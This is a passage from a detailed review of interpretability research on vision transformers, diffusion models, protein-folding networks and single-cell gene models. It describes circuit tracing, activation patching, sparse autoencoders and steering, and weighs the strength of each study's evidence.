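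Gorton calls the paper a "very early report" and says the examples are probably typical, but did not test this systematically. The new curve features respond to drawn curves as expected, which is good evidence that the layer contains this information. Gorton did not remove the features or trace their connections to later layers, so the results don't show whether InceptionV1 uses left and right curves separately. The stronger penalty changes which features the SAE learns but does not change InceptionV1.

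### Do other image networks have the same features?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature, so it is less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

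A quirk that networks share may be better evidence of a common mechanism than a shared function is. Curve detectors in many networks also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues saw this in networks trained on Places365 as well as on ImageNet. They suggest several explanations without favouring one. The training photographs may encourage the response because they include objects like spoked wheels and clocks with markings, or the response may be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors.

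The rest of the evidence for universality is limited, consisting mostly of visual comparisons of what units in different networks respond to. To support the universality hypothesis for circuits, researchers would also need to show that the same weights connect the same features across networks. Olah and colleagues had not done this.

### Tracing connections in vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a text transformer processes words. Automatic methods for finding circuits in text transformers cannot be applied directly to vision transformers.

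The text methods use activation patching between a normal input and a corrupted version that lacks the information being studied. In a sentence, a researcher can swap one name for another and know exactly which position has changed. In an image, a zebra covers many patches, and its outline doesn't line up with their edges. Blanking out those patches would also produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. A picture may have hundreds of patches, far more positions than a sentence has, and a circuit that tracks influences between all of them is too large to read. Faster methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, but gradients in vision transformers are noisy.

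Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use photographs in which software has replaced the main object with plausible background. They treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and the information one passes to another as an edge. All the heads in a layer share one input node, which leaves roughly 2,000 edges in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads.

Their method, Vi-CD, tests the edges one at a time. Each component *v* receives

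Σ [i r(x) + (1 − i) r(x̃)]

where the sum runs over all earlier components that feed into *v*. Here *r*(x) is such a component's output on the original photograph, *r*(x̃) is its output on the version without the object, and *i* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The method switches an edge from 1 to 0 and checks how much the score for the correct class drops relative to other classes. If the drop is below a threshold, the edge stays out.

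Faithfulness here means how often the network still predicts the right class when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original photograph. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 images per class to test ViT-B, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. In ViT-B, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, gave nearly perfect accuracy. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

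These circuits are less self-contained than the figures suggest, because the other 90% of the edges still carry information about the background. A zebra circuit, for example, may rely on information about grassland from the rest of the network. Accuracy was also measured only on images of the target class, so it would not show whether a zebra circuit mistakes horses for zebras. In a separate experiment, combining the circuits for two classes was enough to tell those classes apart, which partly addresses this second problem.

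The circuits also vary with the images used to find them. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class in the same network with different samples of images, and the overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.6 to 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges share 150. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Some of it may be noise, since an edge close to the threshold could pass with one set of images and fail with another. In either case, a single run of the search doesn't identify a definitive circuit for a class such as zebras.

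Żukowska and colleagues used the method to counter typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads the model. For example, OpenCLIP may label a photograph "orange" because someone has added that word to it. The team reversed the usual comparison, treating the image with text as the original and the image without it as the corrupted version, to find the edges that carry the word's influence. They then removed the direction associated with added text from the activations of the components that feed those edges.

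| Added text | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength of the edit to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the first column is less informative than the other two. For the first two kinds of text, the edit recovered most of the lost accuracy with few side effects. Editing the same number of edges outside the circuit did not have this effect, so the circuit does contain edges that matter for the attack.

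### Circuits made of features

Vi-CD shows which components exchange information but not what that information is. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers: a supervised classifier (ViT), a CLIP model, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly represented colours, lines and textures, and those in later layers represented parts of objects and whole objects.

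To build a circuit, they choose the features in the last layer that contribute most to the predicted class, then work backwards, choosing the features in each earlier layer that most affect the ones already chosen. They average each feature over all the patches and use corrected gradients to reduce the noise. With *m* as the score for the correct class, faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

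If the whole network scores 10, an empty circuit scores 2 and the chosen circuit scores 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The table gives averages over many circuit sizes, measured on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| What the circuit consists of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Single units, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
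| Features, uncorrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features clearly work better than single units, especially in CLIP. But the paper illustrates circuits with only three features per layer, and an average over many circuit sizes doesn't show how faithful those small circuits are. A high score also doesn't show that the connections are right. When the researchers removed the circuit's features from one layer of the ViT, the circuit's features in later layers lost 54.5% of their activation on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Much of what drives the later features is therefore outside the circuit.

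In one illustrated circuit, for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for the colour green dominate the first six layers. Features for round shapes appear next, followed by features for round fruit. Finally, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combines colour and shape.

The ViT also has curve detectors, which together cover all directions. The circuit behind one of them detects colour contrasts first, then lines, then a simple curve, and finally a more complex curve, much as in InceptionV1. This is stronger evidence of a recurring circuit than the earlier comparisons between convolutional networks, because the two architectures differ so much. However, it is one example, and the researchers inferred the connections from gradients instead of reading them from weights.

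Some features depend on the architecture. One early feature in the ViT detects L-shaped corners but misses those that straddle several patches. A convolutional network should be much less sensitive to where the corner falls. The ViT also has features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and it combines them into features such as "left side of an object".

The method can also locate errors. ImageNet's pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and the ViT had learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. The researchers examined circuits for seven classes with this kind of problem, using one image per class, and removed the misleading feature from each. On a measure of how well the model distinguishes the real object from the misleading cue alone, where 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method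 that analyses all the training images for each class reached 0.917 on the first measure. The experiment shows that the circuits can help repair known faults, but the researchers already knew which classes had a problem, so it didn't test whether the circuits would reveal new ones.

The study examines attention heads and MLPs only indirectly. It shows that greenness and roundness contribute to the Granny Smith feature, but it does not explain how the intervening layers combine them. By the grades used earlier, this is good evidence of Effect but only partial evidence of Steps.

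### When an image generator decides where things go

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied when an image's content takes shape in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns text prompts into images in 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs on activations from the start, middle and end of the process. To label a feature, they generated many images, identified the objects in them with other software, and recorded which objects usually appeared where the feature had been active.

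With these labels, they could predict roughly where each object in the prompt would appear before the model had completed its first step. At that point, the model's own estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognisable. Such a prediction is Readout-grade evidence, so they also changed the activations. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they tried to confine the apples to the bottom-right quarter of the picture. They added the directions for "apple" to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else:

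inside the quarter: Δ + β Σ f

outside it: Δ − Σ f

Here Δ is what one block of the network contributes at a given position, the *f*s are the directions of the apple features, and β sets the strength.

The effect depended on timing. Early edits moved the objects. Midway through the process, edits no longer changed the layout, but adding a style feature across the whole picture changed its style. Near the end, edits changed only fine texture. A failed edit at one step therefore does not show that a feature has no role. These experiments show that edits along these directions can move an apple, but they do not trace how the network normally determines its position.

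A feature that is easy to interpret may also be a poor tool for control. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 SAEs trained on two newer transformer-based generators that produce an image in a single step. Some of the SAEs reproduced the activations accurately while using little of their dictionary. To make edits, the researchers searched for a feature whose most activating image patches matched a written request. A search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general, so they also tried subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. This produced larger changes of the requested kind on average, but it did not consistently preserve the rest of the picture better.

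Across 1,000 test cases, adding a single feature's direction produced up to 86% of the improvement achieved by a reference method that also uses activations from a finished target image. In one edit to a dress, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in the picture. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and chose the best, so a user who had to fix the strength in advance should expect smaller gains.

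## How do protein-folding networks turn a sequence into a shape?

A protein-folding network takes a string of letters and predicts the position of every atom. Unlike an image model's input, the string is not already laid out in space, so much of the network's task is to find which parts of the string end up next to each other in the folded protein.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence lists them in order, with one letter for each of the 20 types. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. All residues have the same backbone, but each type has its own side chain, which may carry an electric charge or repel water. The order of the residues largely determines how the chain folds.

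Two very common local patterns are the helix, where the chain coils up, and the strand, where it runs nearly straight. A hairpin is two strands that lie side by side and run in opposite directions, joined by a short loop. Helices depend mostly on residues close together in the chain, but a hairpin also needs contacts between residues further apart, which makes it a small but real test of folding.

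### The folding trunk

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied three networks that predict protein structures. OpenFold is an open re-creation of DeepMind's AlphaFold2, and Boltz-1 follows the design of its successor, AlphaFold3. Both take in an alignment, a set of related proteins lined up with the target protein. If two positions tend to change together across the relatives, they probably touch. ESMFold takes its input from ESM-2 instead of an alignment. ESM-2 is a transformer that learned by filling in hidden amino acids in 250 million protein sequences.

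All three networks do most of their computation in a folding trunk, a stack of blocks (48 in ESMFold) that repeatedly update two sets of vectors. The sequence representation has one vector for each residue, and the pairwise representation has one for each pair of residues. A protein of 100 residues has 100 sequence vectors and 10,000 pair vectors.

The two representations exchange information. A sequence-to-pair pathway combines the vectors of two residues to update the vector of their pair. A pair-to-sequence pathway turns each pair's vector into a number that strengthens or weakens the attention between its two residues. The network also updates each pair's vector using the two pairs that connect its residues to a third residue, which helps keep distances consistent. For example, if residue 5 is close to residue 40, and 40 is close to 90, then 5 and 90 cannot be far apart. After the last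 block, a structure module (a diffusion module in Boltz-1) produces the coordinates.

### Copying a hairpin into another protein

Lu and colleagues used activation patching to find where the trunk forms a hairpin. They ran the network on a donor protein that contains a hairpin, then copied the hairpin's activations into a run on a target protein, replacing those for a region with two helices. They also did the reverse, copying activations for helices into runs on proteins with hairpins. In about 10,000 experiments on 200 target proteins, patching both of the trunk's representations at every block transferred the donor's motif about 40% of the time. Patching ESM-2 or the structure module rarely worked. Even replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's in the input worked less often than patching the trunk.

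They then patched one block at a time, mostly in the cases where patching every block had succeeded. The table counts only outputs that passed a plausibility check. For this check, a second network designed new sequences for the patched shape, and a folding network had to fold them back into roughly the same shape.

| Network | Sequence patches that worked | Highest success rate | Pairwise patches that worked | Highest success rate |
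| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESMFold | Blocks 0–6 | 35% | Blocks 19–42 | 22% |
| OpenFold | Blocks 0–7 | 34% | Blocks 18–43 | 24% |
| Boltz-1 | Blocks 0–3 | 7% | Blocks 3–47 | 33% |

In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence representation matters early and the pairwise representation matters late. This pattern does not come from how the cases were selected. When all donor–target pairs were included, with no plausibility check, early sequence patches in ESMFold still reached a success rate of 36.8% and late pairwise patches 15.1%, while early pairwise patches almost never worked.

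Ablations show that information moves from the sequence representation to the pairwise representation in the early blocks. After a sequence patch at block 0, the pairwise representation normally shifts towards the donor's within about ten blocks. When the researchers froze the sequence-to-pair pathway during those blocks, the shift did not happen. Switching the pathway off for 15 blocks at a time reduced the number of motifs formed if the gap began early, but not if it began after block 12. Switching off the pair-to-sequence pathway made little difference at any point, so the early effect is not just a result of disrupting the network.

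The pair-to-sequence result is also a good example of information that a network contains but barely relies on. In ESMFold's late blocks, the numbers this pathway sends to attention distinguish touching residues from others almost perfectly. In the team's first version of the study, *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026), patching the pairwise representation at block 27 increased attention between the donor's touching residues by up to 400%. Yet removing the pathway's contribution eliminated few hairpins.

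### Chemistry early, distances late

To find out what early blocks copy into the pairwise representation, Lu and colleagues looked first at electric charge, because opposite charges help hold the strands of many natural hairpins together. They averaged the sequence vectors of positively charged residues, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and used the result as a charge direction. In both ESMFold and OpenFold, linear probes could barely recover a residue's charge from the pairwise representation at block 0 but recovered it well by about block 15. Charge became somewhat harder to recover in the last dozen blocks.

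The researchers then steered along the charge direction in proteins with two helices joined by a loop, pushing one helix towards positive and the other towards negative. Steering in early blocks produced hairpins in up to 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. Steering by the same amount in random directions typically produced them in 0.2% of cases or less. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them apart. The team acknowledges that the direction may include other properties that differ between the two groups of residues. However, an arbitrary disturbance would not produce both attraction and repulsion.

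Many helices have a water-repelling side that faces the protein's interior and a polar side that faces the water. In a second chemical test, the team built a direction from uncharged residues only and used it to swap the water-repelling and polar signals in 500 helical proteins. In ESMFold, exposure to water rose from 23% to 66% on the originally water-repelling side and fell from 49% to 26% on the other, as if the helix had turned over. OpenFold responded similarly. In Boltz-1, both sides also changed, but exposure on the originally water-repelling side rose only to 47%. The same edit in late blocks had no systematic effect.

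In the late blocks, the pairwise representation encodes distances. A linear probe predicts the distance between residues *i* and *j* from their pair vector *z*:

d = w · z + b

Suppose *z* had only two entries, with *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = 5. A pair at *z* = (2, 1) would have a predicted distance of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 5 = 15 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Moving *z* one unit against the direction of *w*, to (1.4, 0.2), lowers the prediction to 10 Å. Probes like this explained about 90% of the variance in distances in the late blocks of all three networks, but little at the start of the networks.

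When Lu and colleagues steered pairs of residues closer together along this direction, hairpins formed in 16–18% of cases, most often with edits in the middle-to-late blocks. The edits were large, moving each pair 20 standard deviations along the distance direction, and in ESMFold a third of the resulting structures had a break in the chain. But size alone doesn't explain the effect, because steering pairs apart increased their distance by 10.9 Å on average, compared with 0.2 Å for edits of the same size in a random direction.

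### Contacts across the whole protein

A hairpin joins residues that are fairly close in the chain, so patching might work only for local motifs. To test this, the researchers tried to bring together two segments typically 132 residues apart in the chain and 24.5 Å apart in space. They counted an attempt as a success if the intended residues ended up within 8 Å of each other.

| What the researchers patched in | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
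| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise states from a donor whose segments touch | 46.1% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| Sequence states from a donor whose segments touch | 47.7% | 55.5% | 12.4% |
| Pairwise states from a donor whose segments do not touch | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A random pairwise change of the same size | 7.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |

The random changes served as a control. They pulled the whole protein together, which brought some residues into contact by accident, but only 12–19% of the new contacts between the two segments matched the donor's, compared with 79–87% for the real pairwise patches. Patching from a donor whose segments did not touch moved the target's segments further apart.

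These results reach the Effect grade, and the ablations add part of the Steps. The study shows which pathway carries the chemical information and when, but not how the pairwise updates turn charge and water-repellence into distances. Nobody has traced that conversion through the weights the way Taufeeque and colleagues traced path-building in Sokoban.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, found a similar division of labour in ESMFold with a different tool, SAEs trained on both representations at five blocks. A language model labelled 8,567 features and classed 91% of the pairwise features as geometric, compared with 57% of the sequence features. The team also measured what the trunk adds to ESM-2. A probe on ESM-2's final activations identified touching residues with a score of 0.636, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the trunk's features raised this to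 0.954. For an enzyme's active sites, where its chemical reactions happen, the score rose only from 0.978 to 0.984. The trunk therefore seems to add mainly information about relations between residues.

Their map of connections between features has weaker support. Removing a feature changed its supposed partner only 1.42 times as much as a matched control did. They judged about 73% of the connections consistent with known biochemistry. One of the rejected connections runs from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. This connection could be a quirk of the network, a tracing error or a wrong label, and we can't tell which from biochemistry alone.

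### Is Boltz-1 doing the same thing?

The first version of the two-stage claim covered only hairpins in ESMFold. The December 2026 version extended it to helices, four-strand sheets, distant contacts and two more networks, OpenFold and Boltz-1. OpenFold was the easier test because ESMFold's trunk is also based on the AlphaFold2 design, whereas Boltz-1 differs more from ESMFold.

The model's sequence-to-pair pathway exists only in the first four blocks of the trunk, and later blocks refine the pairwise representation without further input from the sequence representation. The early stage is correspondingly short. Charge becomes readable in the pairwise representation within blocks 0–3, and switching off the pathway starting at block 4 does no harm.

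In Boltz-1, however, pairwise patches work from block 3 to block 47, nearly the whole trunk. Lu and colleagues suggest that donor states persist there because nothing overwrites them, whereas in ESMFold and OpenFold the sequence-to-pair updates soon replace an early pairwise patch. If so, the range of blocks where patching works partly reflects where a change can persist, not only where the network computes geometry. The patching results would then be weak evidence of when Boltz-1 builds its geometry. The distance probes are better evidence because they improve through the trunk in all three networks.

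Sequence patches also have little effect in Boltz-1, and the team detected no effect in proteins of up to 1,000 residues. The two stages seem to occur in the same order in all three networks, but how long each stage lasts and whether a given edit works depend on the network's architecture.

An independent study of Boltz-1 fits this account. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained probes for helix, strand and coil (neither helix nor strand) on the sequence representation, then added each probe's direction to that representation. Compared with random edits of the same size, adding the helix direction increased the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the coil direction increased the share in coil by 6.1 points. The strand direction identified strands well, with an F1 score of 0.78,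 but adding it did not noticeably increase strand content at any of 13 layers.

Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that strands depend on pairing, which Boltz-1 stores in the pairwise representation, so edits to the sequence representation cannot change it. That would explain why the distance steering by Lu and colleagues did produce hairpins, though nobody has yet tested the explanation directly. In the earlier work, multiplying the sequence representation by anything from 0 to 2 just before the structure module had almost no effect on distances, while scaling the pairwise representation made the protein expand or contract. The successful helix and coil edits show that the sequence representation can still influence local structure.

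Jedryszek and colleagues found that a probe could identify amino acids almost perfectly at the end of the trunk, but its F1 score fell to 0.66 late in the diffusion module. Scores for identifying helix, strand and coil changed by at most 0.02. The diffusion module may still use the amino acids' identities, because it receives the trunk's output throughout.

### Moving one network's states into another

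Networks that go through similar stages could still use quite different internal representations. Lu and colleagues tested this by moving pair vectors between networks. They ran the same proteins through two networks, rescaled each network's pair vectors to vary equally in all directions, and found the rotation that best mapped one set onto the other. In middle and late blocks, the aligned vectors from OpenFold explained about 90% of the variance in ESMFold's, and those from Boltz-1 explained about 75%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled which pairs corresponded.

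Such an alignment is weak evidence by itself, because all three networks learned from much the same measured structures and usually predict similar shapes. Any two good encodings of distance should therefore have a lot in common. So the team patched the translated states into the receiving network and checked whether hairpins formed. The table gives the highest success rate as a fraction of the rate the receiving network achieved with its own states.

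| Source of the states | Into ESMFold | Into OpenFold | Into Boltz-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESMFold | 100% | 33% | 20% |
| OpenFold | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Boltz-1 | 52% | 37% | 100% |

The states are partly interchangeable, but transfer works much better in some directions than others. The researchers cannot fully explain this asymmetry. Part of the difficulty is that the receiving trunk keeps processing the state it receives. When they skipped that trunk and passed one network's finished pairwise state straight to another's structure or diffusion module, 65–78% of hairpins survived.

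The most convincing test used 200 proteins on which the networks disagreed. If two networks predict the same shape, a successful transfer might only mean that the receiver made its usual prediction. Given OpenFold's final state, ESMFold's module produced distances that correlated at 0.98 with OpenFold's prediction and 0.56 with ESMFold's own. In all six directions of transfer, the output was closer to the source's prediction than to the receiver's.

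For one protein, ESMFold predicted the measured structure while OpenFold predicted a different fold. Patching ESMFold's state into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier barely improved OpenFold's prediction, and its agreement with the measured distances stayed near 0.54. Patching at block 28 raised the agreement to 0.98. The earlier blocks of the two networks therefore do not seem interchangeable, at least for this protein.

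This result goes further than most evidence for universality, because a state from one network can work in another. It is stronger evidence that the networks encode geometry in a similar way late in the trunk than that they compute it in a similar way. The study used existing trained networks, so it doesn't show how much two training runs of the same design would differ. Networks without any pairwise representation, such as SimpleFold, remain untested.

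### Circuits in protein language models

ESM-2 predicts hidden amino acids and not coordinates, but what it learns is the starting point for ESMFold. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, worked with the smallest version, which has six layers. Their tool, ProtoMech, uses transcoders that rebuild each MLP's output from the features active in all earlier layers as well as its own. For layer 3, this is

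y₃ ≈ W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + W₃a₃ + b

where each *a* is a layer's list of features, nearly all of them zero, and each *W* is a learned table of weights.

When ProtoMech replaced the MLPs, probes that assign proteins to families kept 89% of their original performance, and networks that predict the effects of mutations kept 82%. Transcoders that treat each layer separately kept 54% on the family task. Tsui and colleagues then built circuits by adding features in batches, starting with those that contributed most. Circuits with about 150 features on average, under 1% of the total, kept 79% of the performance on families, and similarly small circuits kept 74% on mutations. One feature in a circuit for kinases, a large family of enzymes, responds to a three-residue motif that these enzymes need for their chemistry.

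The circuits behind these figures explain only what the MLPs do with the outputs of the attention heads, which ProtoMech takes from the original model. When the researchers rebuilt the attention as well, errors accumulated from layer to layer and performance fell substantially. They also used the circuits to design protein variants, which beat variants from the separate-layer version in 71% of comparisons. However, those comparisons relied on another neural network's estimates of how well the variants would work, and the researchers did not test the variants in a laboratory.

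Circuits for one task can differ in size between related models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, detect repeated stretches of sequence. In ESM-C, about 25% of the components were enough for 85% faithfulness, whether the repeats were exact, approximate or artificial. ESM-3 needed a larger circuit for approximate repeats than for the other kinds. In both models, only the circuit for approximate repeats also worked well on exact and artificial ones.

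*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, a causal study by Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, comes closest to addressing how a sequence determines a shape. It used a larger ESM-2 and two proteins for which a tiny change in the input greatly changes the predicted contacts. When most of the sequence of one of them, the enzyme MetXA, is hidden, the model fails to predict the contacts between two distant segments. Revealing two more residues raises its recovery of those contacts from 0.02 to 0.58.

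They compared the two runs using SAEs on eight layers. By patching, they found that 2,401 combinations of a feature and a position, or 0.022% of the total, were enough to keep 70% of the recovered contacts. For the second protein, 0.015% was enough. In layer 4, the important features detect short motifs. One activates two positions before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it activates only when an isoleucine, one of the two hidden residues, is revealed. Features in later layers detect whole domains, the large units biologists use to classify proteins, including the one MetXA belongs to. Disabling motif features weakened the domain features that depended on them.

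This account explains more of the steps than most work on protein models, but it is based on two proteins, and the SAEs miss part of the computation. At layer 8 in the second protein, the activity that the SAE did not capture was almost enough by itself to reach the 70% threshold.

### Physics or familiar shapes?

In the contact study, the model recognizes a few motifs, identifies the kind of protein and predicts contacts that suit it. A real protein chain instead folds through intermediate shapes over time, driven by forces among its atoms and with the surrounding water. Folding networks learn mainly from finished structures, so a given block of the trunk need not correspond to a moment in that process.

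The results of the steering experiments have two possible explanations. The network may have learned some physics, namely that opposite charges attract and like charges repel. Or it may have learned only what finished proteins look like, which would produce the same behavior because opposite charges often face each other across real hairpins. Both explanations also fit the experiment on water-repelling residues.

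Removing evolutionary information is a better test of whether a network has learned the physics of folding. A protein folds without information about its relatives, so a network that had learned the physics should not need it either. *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 remained accurate when its alignment of related sequences was badly degraded, but that its accuracy collapsed without an alignment, even for proteins in its training data. Adding a few distant relatives largely restored accuracy, but adding near-identical sequences did not. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that the network uses the alignment to activate structural knowledge stored in its weights, and call it "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm". ESMFold needs no alignment, but this is weak evidence that it learned physics, because ESM-2, the language model it is built on, has already learned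 from millions of related sequences.

Stored knowledge also shows up in individual features. *bish-bash-fold* (Kim, Vonessen and Finn, 2026) trained SAEs on the diffusion modules of AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2, then thinned out the alignment and degraded the sequence. Some features depended on the alignment, some became active only without it, some followed the sequence, and others reflected the model's prior. AlphaFold3 was less sensitive to these changes than Boltz-2, so networks of the same general design can differ in how much they rely on their input. Probes on these features were also better than the networks' confidence score at predicting whether newly designed proteins would succeed in the laboratory, although this doesn't show where the predictive information comes from.

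*Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* finds that when AlphaFold joins two proteins, it relies mainly on their shapes and on patterns at the surfaces where they meet, rather than on matching evolutionary changes in their sequences. This is still knowledge of finished shapes, but it is more general than recognising a protein family.

*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) argues that AlphaFold2 has learned the range of shapes a protein can take, not only its finished shape. As the researchers disturbed more of the network's blocks, its predicted structure for ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, mostly changed gradually before it fell apart. This is weak evidence about physical folding, because a network that had learned only finished shapes could also lose them gradually when damaged. The result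 also depends on the alignment. The same disturbance to the first block moved the predicted structure by 4.7 Å with a small alignment and by 0.75 Å with one four times as large.

These networks seem to have learned regularities of folded shapes, some of them chemical, but there is little sign that they represent the folding process. To learn more, Lu and colleagues propose an experiment on proteins that change shape with acidity, which alters the charge on their histidines. Researchers could steer a network's representation of those charges and compare the predicted shapes with ones measured at different acidities.

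## What have models of genes and cells learned about biology?

Biologists can check a predicted protein shape against a measured one. They can check much less of what a model of a whole cell has learned, because they know only a fraction of the cases where one gene controls another. Many hope that networks trained on enough cells will have learned some of the rest.

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active. An active gene produces RNA copies, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in thousands of individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on such data from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the genes together with their measured levels. During training, part of this information is hidden, and the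 model predicts it from the rest.

### Co-expression and regulation

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together. One gene regulates another if changing the first changes the activity of the second. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, carry out much of this regulation.

Suppose gene A codes for a transcription factor that switches on genes B and C. In every undisturbed cell, B is twice as active as A, and C is three times as active as A. C is then always 1.5 times as active as B, so a network can predict a hidden value for C equally well from B or A. But suppressing A in a laboratory lowers both B and C, while suppressing B does not affect C. Geneformer and scGPT learned mostly from undisturbed cells, and data from such cells cannot show whether A or B controls C.

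Researchers can distinguish them with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which lowers the activity of a chosen gene. One dataset covers 2,024 suppressed genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line.

### Attention as a map of regulation

Some researchers treat the attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) examined this practice with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. In the main test, he ranked genes by their attention score with each suppressed gene and checked whether the genes that changed when it was suppressed came near the top.

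The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Kendiukhov also ranked genes by their correlation with the suppressed gene and by simple statistics, such as how much each gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The table shows the results for K562 and for RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

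| Basis for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average activity and detection rate combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562, each of the three simple statistics alone scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the laboratory suppresses, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It still scores well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. In the retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation, but again it added nothing to the simple statistics. When Kendiukhov compared changed genes only with unchanged genes of similar activity and variance, the score for attention in K562 fell to 0.609.

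The attention weights do have biological structure. In Geneformer's early layers, they partly match known physical interactions between proteins, with an AUROC of 0.64 at the first layer. In late layers, they match TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. It is unclear how much of the TRRUST match reflects only gene activity, because the paper reports in one place that correcting for activity removes about 76% of the signal and in another that 97% survives.

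Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST. Switching off the top 50 lowered the K562 score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant drop. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. He concluded that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

That conclusion goes too far, because the score measures how well the attention weights match the experiments, not how well Geneformer does its own task. Switching off the TRRUST-ranked heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as switching off an equal number of random heads. The test may also have been unable to detect some effects. The scores appear to come from attention in layer 13, which has the same baseline of 0.704, and changes to later layers cannot alter attention there. This would explain why switching off every head in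 layer 14, or the MLP in layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. The heads that best match TRRUST probably tend to be in late layers too, so removing some of them could not have changed the score.

The comparison with simple statistics doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger part of the study. Its main weakness, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, is that it lacks a positive control. Nobody has shown that the procedure would detect regulatory knowledge in a model that had it.

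### An atlas of features

A network could still represent gene regulation outside its attention weights. Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) therefore trained SAEs on the activations of every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

To annotate a feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether unusually many of them shared a gene list in any of five databases. If 200 of 20,000 genes are on a list for cell division, 20 random genes will include 0.2 of them on average, so finding eight would be strong evidence of a link. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features and 29% to 34% of scGPT's had at least one such annotation. One feature in Geneformer's first layer responds to MKI67, TOP2A, CDK1 and other genes that are active when cells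 divide.

An annotation shows that a feature's genes belong together, but co-expression would produce the same grouping. For example, dividing cells switch on their division genes at the same time, regardless of which ones control the others.

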